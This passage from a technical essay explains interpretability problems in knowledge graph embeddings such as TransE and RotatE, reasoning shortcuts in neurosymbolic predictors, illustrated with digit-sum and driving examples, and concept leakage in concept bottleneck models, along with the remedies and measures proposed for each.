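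Real training doesn't reach perfect scores, but that weakens the conclusion only a little. If each equation is off by a vector of length at most ε, subtracting one from the other shows that a and b are at most ε apart, so fitting the marriage more accurately forces the two spouses' vectors closer together.

*RotatE* (2019) solves this problem by using rotations instead of additions. Each entry in an entity's vector is a complex number, which can be pictured as a point in a plane, and the relation rotates each point by some angle. Two half turns return a point to its start, so a half turn can represent marriage even when the spouses have different vectors. *A Survey of Knowledge Graph Embedding and Their Applications* (2021) states that a relation is symmetric if and only if every entry of its vector is 1 (no turn) or −1 (a half turn).

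RotatE can also chain relations by adding their angles. A niece can be a sister's daughter, so the angles for "niece" can be the sum of those for "sister" and "daughter". But a sum doesn't depend on the order. Let m be the angle for "has mother" in some entry of the vectors, and f the angle for "has father". To get from Ann to her mother's father, the model turns by m and then by f. To get to her father's mother, it turns by f and then by m. Since

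m + f = f + m

in every entry, Ann's grandfather on one side and her grandmother on the other end up with the same vector. *Block-Diagonal Orthogonal Relation and Matrix Entity for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) uses this pair of grandparents to show why a model needs operations whose order matters. TransE has the same problem, because addition ignores order too. The route to each grandparent uses two facts, so if each of the four facts is off by at most ε, the grandparents are at most 4ε apart.

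*Relation Embedding with Dihedral Group in Knowledge Graph* (2019) fixes this by allowing reflections as well as rotations. Flipping the point (1, 0) across the horizontal axis leaves it in place, and a quarter turn then moves it to (0, 1). If the quarter turn comes first, the flip moves the point to (0, −1). *Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) surveys other successors of RotatE that use quaternions, four-part numbers whose multiplication also depends on order.

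Neither fix gives siblings separate vectors, because rotations and reflections can both be undone. If two children have the same mother, undoing "has mother" from her vector leads to a single point, and a model that has to match her vector exactly must put both children there.

In practice, training pushes towards these outcomes but doesn't guarantee them, since it only requires true facts to score higher than false ones. Some models also avoid them in principle. Schockaert and Gutiérrez-Basulto call a model fully expressive if, for any graph, some choice of vectors separates the facts in the graph from all the others. TransE isn't fully expressive, but BoxE, which represents relations by regions, can be if its vectors have enough dimensions. Rules can also be a problem. *Modelling Monotonic and Non-Monotonic Attribute Dependencies with Embeddings* (Schockaert, 2021) studies models that build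 an entity's embedding by pooling the embeddings of its known attributes. It proves that some of the most popular kinds can't capture even basic rules of the form "whatever has these attributes also has that one", though others can.

Someone who reads the graph to understand the system sees a grandfather and a grandmother as two nodes with different names and facts. But a program that computes with the vectors may get nearly the same numbers for both and treat them alike, and no edge in the graph shows this.

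### Whether trained vectors keep the graph's classes

Developers often assume that similar entities have similar vectors. Jain, Kalo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Embeddings Actually Capture Knowledge Graph Semantics?* by trying to recover each entity's class from its vector. They used six kinds of embedding, including TransE, and two standard graphs. The larger graph, from the Yago knowledge base, has 123,181 entities and more than a million facts.

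The researchers set classification tasks at three levels of detail. At the top level, a classifier had to distinguish persons, organizations, bodies of water and products. At the second, it had to distinguish kinds of person, such as artists and politicians, and at the third, kinds of artist or ten kinds of scientist. The researchers trained three types of classifier on 80% of the entities and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was very good at the top level and got worse at each level below. For the kinds of scientist in Yago, the F1 score (a measure of correct labeling that runs from 0 to 100) fell below 20. When the researchers used programs to group the vectors without any labels, the results were even worse.

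Jain and colleagues compared the classifiers with SDType, a simple statistical method that guesses an entity's class from the relations it takes part in. SDType did about as well as the embeddings on the most detailed classes, which they treat as strong evidence against the embeddings. The result also suggests that the graph contains too little information. They found that people in Yago have birthplaces and citizenships whatever their profession, while the relations that would separate an artist from a politician are rare or missing. A physicist and a chemist are therefore nearly in the position of Ann and Ben, and no method could do much better from the connections alone.

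Trained vectors tend to preserve broad classes. *Benchmark and Best Practices for Biomedical Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020) trained RotatE on a large medical vocabulary and projected the vectors onto a plane. Devices, anatomy and chemicals formed tight, separate clusters, although physiology overlapped heavily with disorders. This was a favorable case because the vocabulary is largely organized around these groups.

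*Do Similar Entities have Similar Embeddings?* (Hubert, Paulheim and colleagues, 2023) examines similarity within classes. It counts two entities as similar if the graph contains similar facts about them. In the paper's example, Bob and Julie both play the guitar but live in different cities and have different friends, so they share one of five direct facts, a similarity of 0.2. Both cities are in Germany, so Bob and Julie have more in common two steps out, where they share three of six connections.

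One study compared each entity's closest neighbors by facts with its closest neighbors by vectors in six graphs, and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap for the ten closest neighbors by direct facts ranged from 0.03 to 0.37 across eight models on a graph from the Freebase database. The highest average on any of the six graphs was 0.71, on a small one with 2,389 entities. Overlap also varied by class of entity. The model TransE scored 0.64 for Spanish municipalities and 0.33 for music playlists, while TuckER did better on the playlists (0.63) than on the municipalities (0.55).

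The models also relied on different facts. When TransE placed bands close together, 79% of the facts they shared were about genre and 17% were about where they were founded. For RDF2Vec, which learns from random walks through the graph, the figures were 53% and 38%. The closeness of two bands in such a space is therefore not enough to tell what they have in common.

Models are usually judged by how well they predict missing facts, but that is a poor guide to any of this. Hubert and colleagues found that prediction success correlated strongly with the overlap for the ten closest neighbors by direct facts (0.66 to 0.94, depending on the model) but much less with the overlap for the hundred closest (−0.08 to 0.59). Each correlation is based on only six graphs, so the exact values could easily change. In *Behavioral Testing of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models for Link Prediction*, Ben Rim, Lawrence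 and colleagues (2021) tested separate prediction abilities and found that a model ranked second to last overall was the best at one of them.

### What the repairs achieve

One explanation for the poor results is that most methods ignore the schema that comes with many knowledge graphs. A schema lists the classes and the kinds of entity that each relation can connect. Alam, van Harmelen and Acosta observe in *Towards Semantically Enriched Embeddings for Knowledge Graph Completion* that most current algorithms treat a graph as only labeled nodes and arrows, and so miss what the schema expresses.

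*Schema First! Learn Versatile Knowledge Graph Embeddings by Capturing Semantics with MASCHInE* (2023) trains the model on the schema before the individual facts. Entities of the same class then clustered more, most visibly on a graph taken from Yago. TuckER had often scored highest in the comparison by Hubert and colleagues, but its vectors didn't form clusters by class at all in these tests. A model can place entities with similar facts close together and still not sort them into the classes that people use.

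A more ambitious fix would make the geometry follow logic. Schockaert and Gutiérrez-Basulto describe an approach in which each individual is a point and each property is a region. The rule "whatever is P and Q is also R" then holds if the overlap of regions P and Q lies inside region R, so a person could read the rule off the geometry. But regions are hard to learn in spaces with many dimensions, so researchers use only simple shapes such as boxes and cones.

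The shape used to represent concepts determines which logic the model can express. If every concept is a disc, there is no concept for "not red", because the area outside a disc isn't a disc. Leemhuis, Oezcep and Wolter argue in *Towards Explainable Knowledge Graph Embeddings by Respecting Logical Commitments* that attaching symbols to a learned model doesn't explain what it learned unless the reasoning with those symbols also matches the geometry. They analyze a model based on cones, which can represent negation. Their paper is a proposal about what an explanation would require. A journal rejected it in 2022, and one reviewer objected that it neither presented nor tested an actual embedding of this kind.

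InterpretE computes a second, readable embedding from the trained one, which it leaves unchanged. In *Towards Interpretable Embeddings*, Jain, Domingues and colleagues first choose features that are common in the graph, such as "born in Europe". For each feature, they train a classifier to find the flat boundary that best separates entities with the feature from those without it. An entity's coordinate for the feature is its distance from that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This converts a vector with a hundred or more unnamed entries into a short list of named ones.

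To measure the effect, they checked how often an entity's ten nearest neighbors matched it on the chosen features. They also tested the classifiers on entities held back from training, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The ranges below cover five embedding models.

| Features | Neighbor match before | Neighbor match after | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
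| City: continent | 0.90–0.97 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Person: continent of birth | 0.69–0.87 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.84–0.94 |
| Person: six occupations | 0.66–0.81 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.74–0.78 |
| Scientist: six major prizes | 0.51–0.58 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.84–0.98 |
| Film: five genres | 0.21–0.22 | 0.72–0.81 | 0.65–0.72 |

The neighbor scores are not entirely reliable. For gender alone, kappa was almost 1, so nearly all neighbors should have matched after the repair. But the score rose only from about 0.06 to 0.08, and the definition of the measure doesn't explain why it stayed so low.

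The kappa values are the more informative result. A flat boundary through the original vectors was enough to pick out prizewinners and continents of birth, so the embedding already contained these features, even though its neighborhoods didn't reflect them. This qualifies the more pessimistic reading of the 2021 study, because someone who knows what to look for can recover a distinction that is invisible in an embedding's clusters. However, the test favored success because the researchers chose features with plenty of examples.

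Someone also has to choose the features. The team tried having a small language model, Mistral-7B, suggest them, but its suggestions changed with the wording of the prompt and were sometimes too specific, so the team went back to selecting features from statistics about the graph. The readable version leaves out any feature that wasn't selected, even if the original vectors contain it.

Editing the readable version doesn't change any predictions of missing facts either, because the program that makes them still uses the original vectors.

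## How a network can satisfy the rules with the wrong concepts

Anyone can read the rules of a neurosymbolic predictor, but its concept encoder usually learns from final answers alone. If two groundings give the same answers under the rules, the training loss does not favor the right one. A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong grounding that still satisfies the rules and gives correct answers in training.

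### Swapping red lights and pedestrians

The driving system stops if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise goes. Suppose its encoder has swapped the two concepts, so that pedestrians turn on the "red light" node and red lights turn on the "pedestrian" node. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving such an encoder to an ambulance, which may drive through a red light on an emergency call but must still stop for pedestrians. The table shows what happens under both rules.

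| In the street | On the display | Ordinary rule: system's answer | Emergency rule: right answer | Emergency rule: system's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go (right) | Go | Go |
| Red light only | "Pedestrian" | Stop (right) | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | "Red light" | Stop (right) | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop (right) | Stop | Stop |

Under the ordinary rule, the network always gives the right answer, but its explanation is wrong whenever there is only a pedestrian or only a red light. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the four combinations of pedestrian and red light are the only possible situations. Under the emergency rule, the ambulance drives at a pedestrian while its display shows a red light.

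The swap also undermines formal verification, in which engineers use a program to prove that a system has some property. They could give a valid proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is on, but with the concepts swapped, this would only prove that the car stops when the network detects a red light.

A shortcut matters to people who read the concepts or reuse them under another rule, but it does no harm to someone who only wants correct answers in familiar situations.

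### Digit sums with more than one solution

Researchers often study shortcuts with images of handwritten digits. A network gives each of two images a digit label, and a fixed rule adds the labels. Training supplies the correct sum but not the digits. One small version, MNIST-Half, uses the digits 0 to 4 and only four sums:

0 + 0 = 0

0 + 1 = 1

2 + 3 = 5

2 + 4 = 6

The first sum forces the network to label a 0 correctly, and the second then does the same for a 1. Let a be the label it gives to images of a 2. To get the third and fourth sums right, it must label images of a 3 as 5 − a and images of a 4 as 6 − a. Since the labels only run from 0 to 4, a can be 2, 3 or 4.

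| | Label for a 2 | Label for a 3 | Label for a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (a = 2) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shortcut (a = 3) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut (a = 4) | 4 | 1 | 2 |

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) lists the same three solutions. Adding the sum 3 + 4 = 7 to the training data removes both shortcuts. The labels for 3 and 4 add up to (5 − a) + (6 − a) = 11 − 2a, which equals 7 only if a is 2. The shortcuts would give sums of 5 and 3. Adding 1 + 1 = 2 would remove neither shortcut, because all three solutions already give 1 the same label.

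### The definition and the count

The formal definition, as Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give it, has two conditions. Let x be an input, y its right answer, K the rules and θ the weights of the network. Training tries to maximize the likelihood of the right answers:

L(θ) = average of log p(y | x; K, θ) over the training examples

A model takes a reasoning shortcut if both of these hold:

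L(θ) = the highest value that any weights can reach

p(C | x; θ) ≠ p\*(G | x)

C stands for the concepts the model outputs and G for the true ones, so the second line means that the model's concept probabilities differ from the true ones. A network that is simply bad at recognizing digits gets sums wrong and so fails the first condition. Only the second condition involves the true concepts, and training on answers does not test it.

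If each input determines its concepts and the concepts determine the answer, it is possible to count the shortcuts. Imagine a table α that lists, for every true combination of concepts g, the combination α(g) that the network outputs instead. Then:

number of shortcuts = number of tables with rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every g in training, minus 1

"Red light" and "pedestrian" make four combinations, of which one means "go" and three mean "stop". A table may replace each "stop" combination with any of the three, including itself, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 tables fit the rule. One of these is the correct table, and the other 26 are shortcuts. Adding "green light", which the rule ignores, gives six combinations for "stop" and two for "go", so 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 tables fit.

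These tables are all-or-nothing, but a network can also divide its probability among several of them. For predictors that use probabilistic logic, Marconato and colleagues report a proof that every such mixture combines all-or-nothing shortcuts. Reducing the number of all-or-nothing shortcuts to zero therefore rules out the mixtures too.

The encoder's design also affects the number of shortcuts. Suppose the input shows two bits (each 0 or 1) and the rule checks whether they differ. An encoder that looks at both bits together can learn any of 15 shortcuts. If one encoder is instead applied to each bit separately, the only possible shortcut is to swap 0 and 1. This restriction requires no concept labels, but it only works when a program can separate the parts of the input. This is easy for two digits in separate images, but a street scene first needs a program to find the objects, and that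 program makes mistakes.

### Shortcuts as symmetries

Takemura and colleagues describe shortcuts as symmetries of the constraints, meaning changes to the labels that leave every constraint satisfied. The knowledge graph has this kind of symmetry, since Ann's and Ben's names could be swapped without changing any fact.

Suppose a network has to label the digits 0 to 3, using each label once, and is given only the sums 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. It can swap the labels within either pair or exchange the two pairs, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 labelings satisfy both sums, and only one of them is correct. If a person labels the 1, the second sum determines the label for the 2. The labels for 0 and 3 can still be swapped, so the person has to label one of those as well.

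Checking only whether two labels can be swapped can miss shortcuts. Suppose three nodes take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each node must be one step ahead of the node before it, with 0 following 2. The intended solution is 012, but 120 and 201 also work. Swapping two labels in any of these solutions breaks a constraint, but rotating all three gives another valid solution. In this example, labeling one node is enough to identify the intended solution.

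A program can look for shortcuts before training by searching for a second solution to the constraints. Deciding whether the intended solution is the only one is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but on eight benchmark tasks the search took about half a second or less. It found between 1 and 35 shortcuts in the four digit tasks and reached its limit of 10,000 in the other four, including two driving tasks. For those four, Takemura and colleagues used two to eight made-up examples instead of the full training data, so the real tasks may have fewer shortcuts.

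### A test that a network can pass with every digit wrong

The task with 35 shortcuts is MNIST-EvenOdd, a standard test that uses all ten digits but only eight sums:

0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12

1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12

No sum combines an even digit with an odd one. The first line has six solutions and the second line has six, which makes 36 in all, one of them correct. (Andolfi and Giunchiglia give 49 shortcuts instead of 35, and their list of sums has 7 + 9 where 1 + 9 belongs.) Two of the shortcuts are worth writing out:

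| Digit in the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted labels | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Three labels only | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The shifted labels are 5 too high for the digits below 5 and 5 too low for the rest. Every training sum has one digit from each group, so the errors cancel. A network with these labels would get all the training sums right and every digit wrong. Tested on all 100 pairs of digits, it would get 50 sums right, and the version with three labels would get 24 right.

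Adding one more sum, 0 + 1 = 1, would remove all 35 shortcuts. In every solution, the label for a 0 is at least 0 and the label for a 1 is at least 1, so the two labels can add up to 1 only if both are at their minimum, which is true only in the correct solution.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained four kinds of neurosymbolic model on 6,720 pairs of images from this task, with ten runs of each. Given only the sums, the models labeled 3% to 13% of the digits correctly on average. Always guessing the same digit would score about 10%. The two kinds based on probabilistic logic used only about three of the ten labels, which fits the last row of the table. In a second task, Kand-Logic, where the models look for patterns in colored shapes, they got 35% to 39% of the shapes and colors right.

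### Labeling the concepts

The obvious remedy is to have people label concepts as well as answers. Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared it with two remedies that don't need these human labels. One, reconstruction, adds a second network that redraws the image from the first network's concept labels. This discourages using one label for several digits, but it would not rule out the shifted labels in the table. The other rewards the network for using all the labels about equally often.

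The table gives average F1 scores for the digits across runs, on a scale from 0 to 100. DeepProbLog is the same kind of probabilistic predictor as the one in the driving example. The other two columns show results for the semantic loss and logic tensor networks.

| Training on MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| With reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
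| With even use of labels | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| With every 4 and 9 labeled | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| With even use and every 4 and 9 labeled | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| With all three remedies | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| With prototypes | 96 | 98 | 95 |

Labeling every 4 and 9 takes a lot of work, because these digits occur in four of the eight sums, or about 3,360 of the training pairs if the sums are equally common. In theory, these labels should leave no shortcut for an encoder that labels each image separately and consistently. Once the 4 is right, the first line of sums determines all the other even digits, and the 9 does the same for the odd ones. In the experiment, the labels helped little until the researchers combined them with the reward for even use, and the semantic loss still did badly with both. Removing the shortcuts in theory therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find the right solution.

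Labels also have to cover enough combinations of concepts. A flexible encoder can fit every labeled scene and still use wrong concepts in unlabeled combinations, and each added yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations. A large vision model can do the labeling, but Marconato and colleagues cite findings that such models get even some basic visual concepts wrong.

### Prototypes

The last row of the table used ten labeled images, one for each digit. The method is to compute a *prototype* for each concept, which is the average embedding of its labeled examples. The encoder turns a new image into an embedding z and compares it with the prototypes. If m is the prototype for concept c, the probability of c is:

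p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m‖²) / (sum of the same expression over all the concepts in the group)

The closer an image is to the prototype for 4, the more likely the network is to label it 4. When the network gets a sum wrong, training moves the embeddings of the two images, and the prototypes nearest each image affect its move most. An image that looks like the labeled 4 is therefore unlikely to end up classified as a 9 just because a 9 would also satisfy the sum. In an ordinary encoder, the labeled examples don't directly affect how training adjusts the network for an unlabeled image.

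The theoretical guarantee assumes that the images of each concept form a separate cluster. Under that assumption, labeling one image per concept removes as many shortcuts as labeling every image.

To test whether the prototypes or the labels improved accuracy, the researchers trained ordinary encoders on the same labeled images, along with more than 150 altered copies. On the digits, these encoders reached 33% to 64% accuracy, compared with 95% to 98% with prototypes. On the colored shapes, they reached 90% to 92%, compared with 91% to 94% with prototypes, so the labels account for nearly all of the gain there.

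The method depends heavily on having a labeled example of every concept. On the colored shapes, the F1 score of DeepProbLog with prototypes fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no labeled example, and to 42 when two had none. Without labels or prototypes, DeepProbLog scored 25.

### More tasks and stricter rules

Another remedy is to train the same encoder on several tasks. If the driving system also trains on emergencies, it has to distinguish a lone red light from a pedestrian, and the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 3. The remaining three only confuse a lone pedestrian with a pedestrian and a red light together, a distinction neither rule requires. This method needs correct answers for the emergency scenes, but no concept labels.

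Some extra tasks rule out more wrong concepts than others. Suppose the training data contains one image pair showing 4 and 5 and another showing 3 and 2, and the network labels each image separately with a digit from 0 to 9. If the network only has to output the correct sums, 9 and 5, it can assign digits to the images in 60 ways. If it must also output whether the first digit is larger than the second, 15 remain. If it must output the sum and the product, 4 remain. Marconato and colleagues state that the sum and the product together leave only the correct digits, but swapping 4 and 5 changes neither. With all three tasks, only the correct assignment remains, but each pair needs three answers instead of one.

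Developers can also add constraints to the rules. In the driving system, they could state that a light can't be red and green at once. A pedestrian in front of a green light would then expose the swap, because the network would report both a red light and a green light. This method needs no labels, but someone has to know which constraint is missing. It doesn't help with addition, where no constraint is missing.

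A more general constraint requires every digit to have its own label. In the analysis by Takemura and colleagues, this reduces the shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd from 35 to 1, the shifted labeling. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) put the rules and constraints into a single matrix that the network uses during training. They conclude that how developers connect the rules to the network is critical for reducing shortcuts. But no encoding of the eight sums can distinguish the shifted labels from the correct ones without further information.

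### Estimating which concepts are uncertain

Ordinary predictors tend to be confident even in wrong concepts, so if some shortcuts remain, they often can't warn people which concepts to distrust. The driving rule shows why. Suppose the encoder can't tell whether the figure in front of the car counts as "red light" or "pedestrian", and gives each a probability of 0.5. The rule treats the two as independent, so the probability of "go" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The right answer is "stop", so training penalizes this. The penalty disappears only if at least one of the two probabilities is 1, so training on answers pushes the encoder toward unjustified certainty.

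The *bears* method trains several encoders to find different groundings that all fit the answers. On the four sums of MNIST-Half, the encoders would have to match on 0 and 1 but could differ on 2, 3 and 4. Averaging their outputs shows this disagreement as uncertainty. According to Marconato and colleagues, 5 to 10 encoders are enough in practice. A newer method, *NeSyDM*, trains a single encoder that fills in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on those already chosen. It flags wrong concepts at least as well as *bears* does.

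These methods need no concept labels, but they don't correct any concepts either. They can reduce the number of labels needed by showing people which concepts to label first. In the example with eight solutions for the digits 0 to 3, each label has four possible values, so one label can separate at most four solutions. Two well-chosen labels are enough to separate all eight. Without such guidance, the safe option would be to label all four digits.

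### Street scenes

The remedies work much less well on real driving images. BDD-OIA has about 22,500 frames from car cameras, four possible actions and 21 concepts, such as red lights and pedestrians. Andolfi and Giunchiglia had 126 frames labeled yes or no for each concept. Prototypes raised DeepProbLog's average F1 score for the concepts from 8 to 16, but results varied by about 15 points between runs, so even this small gain is uncertain. With prototypes, the model did use far more of the possible concept combinations.

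They also varied the number of additional frames labeled only with the right action. As that number grew, an ordinary encoder trained with the same concept labels got much worse at identifying the concepts, because the extra action labels gave the shortcuts more weight relative to the concept labels. The concept performance of the model with prototypes stayed about the same.

Part of the problem is that the labels can record why the car should stop rather than everything in the scene. In one frame, pedestrians cross in front of the car while the traffic light is red, but the annotators didn't mark "pedestrian" because they considered the light the reason for stopping. A network that reproduced this label perfectly would omit those pedestrians from its display.

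Takemura and colleagues estimated how many concepts someone would have to fix by hand to remove every shortcut. One or two were enough in the digit tasks. BDD-OIA required all 21, so with the few made-up examples they used, the rules saved no labeling. An August 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists four remedies researchers have tried on this dataset, including concept labels and prototypes, but none prevented all the shortcuts.

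### When the network also learns the rule

All of these examples have a fixed rule. A concept bottleneck model's label predictor also learns its rule, which allows many more ways to be right for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model must output 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even, and its training data includes every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model might correctly label even digits 0 and odd digits 1, then learn to subtract the second label from the first. This correctly gives 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. But for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1, which isn't a valid answer, even though both concepts are correct.

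## How a concept's value carries information its name does not mention

Suppose the grounding is right, and the "red light" value is above 0.5 exactly when there is a red light. The value can still leak other information, because people read it as yes or no while the label predictor uses the exact number.

### Two bits in one number

Suppose "red light" is the driving system's only concept, and the car must stop for a red light or for a barrier across the road. Each is present half the time, independently of the other. Joint training of the encoder and the label predictor could settle on these values:

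| Red light | Barrier | Value of "red light" | Reading at a threshold of 0.5 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | No | Go |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | No | Stop |
| Yes | No | 0.8 | Yes | Stop |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Yes | Stop |

Every reading is correct, so the concept is 100% accurate. But its four equally common values carry 2 bits of information, one about the red light and one about the barrier. A label predictor that predicts a stop whenever the value is above 0.15 is always right. A predictor given only the true yes or no for the red light couldn't tell the first two rows apart, so it would be right at most 75% of the time. When the car stops for a barrier alone, its display shows "red light 0.2", which doesn't explain the stop to a person.

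The concept loss does little to prevent this. The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the true value. The values in the table have an average loss of 0.164. If the network gave 0.1 for every no and 0.9 for every yes, the loss would be 0.105, so the leak adds 0.059. But it can reduce the task loss by up to 0.347, because without it the label predictor has to guess half the time. The weight λ on the concept loss would have to be about 6 before the leak no longer reduced the total loss. Even then, the encoder could use 0.001 and 0.002 instead of 0.1 and 0.2. The leak would then add almost nothing to the concept loss, and the label predictor would only need larger weights to tell the two values apart.

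A probability can leak information even when it correctly reflects the encoder's uncertainty. Fog makes a red light harder to recognize, so a good encoder might give "red light" a probability of 0.7 in fog and 0.99 in clear air. Fog is also a reason to drive slowly, so a label predictor can learn to treat 0.7 as a sign of fog.

### How researchers found it

Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) showed that concept values encode more than the concepts they are named for. They suspected that the cause was joint training, in which the task loss also shapes the encoder, and suggested training the encoder without the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested whether that is enough to keep out the extra information.

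In one experiment, researchers removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct value of both was "no" for every image. They then froze the encoder and trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's two output probabilities. The true concept values are useless for this task, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

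The encoder was not trained on the task, so it can't have learned to encode information about it. Mahinpei and colleagues explain the result by how a classifier computes a probability. The value for "is a 4" depends on how far an image is from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it carries some information about the shape of every digit. The value had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and a predictor given only that position could tell odd from even 86% of the time.

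Meaningless concepts leak in the same way. The researchers defined each concept as whether an image fell on one side of a random flat boundary in the space of pixel values. As they added more of these concepts, the accuracy of the odd-or-even predictor approached the 99% that a network reached using the pixels directly. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the concepts matter to the answer. In their medical example, a network's probability for "increased tremors" could predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors and the disease were only weakly related in the data.

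Leakage gets worse when the concept set is incomplete. Another test used three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was "yes" if at least two of them were true. The researchers gave a jointly trained model only two of the three and scored it by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case. The best possible AUC from the true values of two concepts is 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Its accuracy was above 90% with the lower settings of λ, although two true concept values allow only 75%, because they determine the answer in half of cases and leave a 50% chance of guessing correctly in the rest. The paper gives this limit as about 83%. Each of the two nodes also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

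Adding an unlabeled node to capture the missing concept did not reliably work. Removing the correlations between nodes did not stop leakage, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though the square depends entirely on the number.

A year later, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez described how two correct concepts can together leak information about the label. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail. If an encoder gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and does the reverse for dogs, the label predictor can tell them apart by comparing the two numbers. They attribute leakage to two shortcomings that it compensates for. The concepts may leave out something the answer depends on, and most encoders predict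 each concept separately, so they can't represent the fact that an animal with fur won't have scales.

### Information about other concepts

A concept's value can also leak information about another named concept. This can happen even with a complete concept set, if the label predictor is too simple for the task.

Suppose a system inspects traffic lights that have only a red and a green lamp. The light works if exactly one lamp is lit, so the two concepts determine the answer. But no weighted sum of two true yes-or-no values can separate the working lights from the faulty ones. If the label predictor is a weighted sum, the encoder can compensate:

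| Lamps lit | "Red" | "Green" | Sum | Answer if "working" means a sum above 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Faulty |
| Red only | 0.99 | 0.40 | 1.39 | Working |
| Green only | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.39 | Working |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | Faulty |

Again, all the concepts are correct at a threshold of 0.5. But "red" is 0.99 when only the red lamp is lit and 0.60 when the green lamp is lit too, so the "red" value also shows whether the green lamp is lit. The encoder has done the reasoning that was supposed to happen in the label predictor, where it could be inspected.

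Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a score for each kind of leakage. Let C₁ and C₂ be the true values of two concepts, Ĉ₁ and Ĉ₂ the network's values, and Y the right answer. H is the uncertainty in a quantity and I is mutual information, both in bits. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the scores as follows, with any negative result counted as 0:

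concept-task leakage (CTL) = (I(Ĉ₁;Y) − I(C₁;Y)) / H(Y)

interconcept leakage (ICL) = (I(Ĉ₁;Ĉ₂) − I(C₁;C₂)) / √(H(Ĉ₁) × H(Ĉ₂))

CTL measures how much more information the network's value for a concept carries about the right answer than the true value does, as a fraction of the answer's total uncertainty. In the barrier example, the answer has 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The true value provides 0.31 bits of information about it and the network's value provides all 0.81, so CTL is (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81 = 0.62. ICL measures how much information two concept values carry about each other. In the traffic light example, with all four cases equally common, ICL is 1, its maximum.

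Parisini and colleagues report in their abstract that the two scores strongly predict how a model behaves when people correct its concepts, and do so better than earlier measures.

### What the measures detect and miss

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a different quantity:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

This is the number of bits that the network's values add about the answer for someone who already knows all the true concept values. It can disagree completely with the other two scores, as four constructed cases show:

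| Case | CTL | ICL | I(Y;Ĉ\|C) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red light" also encodes the barrier | 0.62 | (one concept) | 0.5 |
| "Red light" encodes only the barrier | 0 | (one concept) | 0.5 |
| "Red" and "green" reveal each other | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Fur" and "tail" are equal for cats and different for dogs | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second case, a node has the wrong grounding and responds to barriers instead of red lights. Barriers happen to carry exactly as much information about the answer as red lights do, so CTL, which compares only amounts of information, does not detect the problem, although concept accuracy would reveal it. In the last case, an irrelevant detail of the picture determines whether "fur" is 0.8 or 0.9, and "tail" takes the same value as "fur" for cats and the other value for dogs. Neither number alone carries information about the animal or the other number, so both scores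 are 0, but the two numbers together identify the animal. A label predictor that only computes a weighted sum could not use this code.

The traffic-light example is the reverse, because the true concepts already determine the answer. Nothing can add information about the answer beyond those concepts, so I(Y;Ĉ|C) is 0. I(Y;Ĉ|C) is the right measure for checking whether the answer contains information from outside the named concepts, but checking whether each number represents the concept it is named after requires CTL and ICL.

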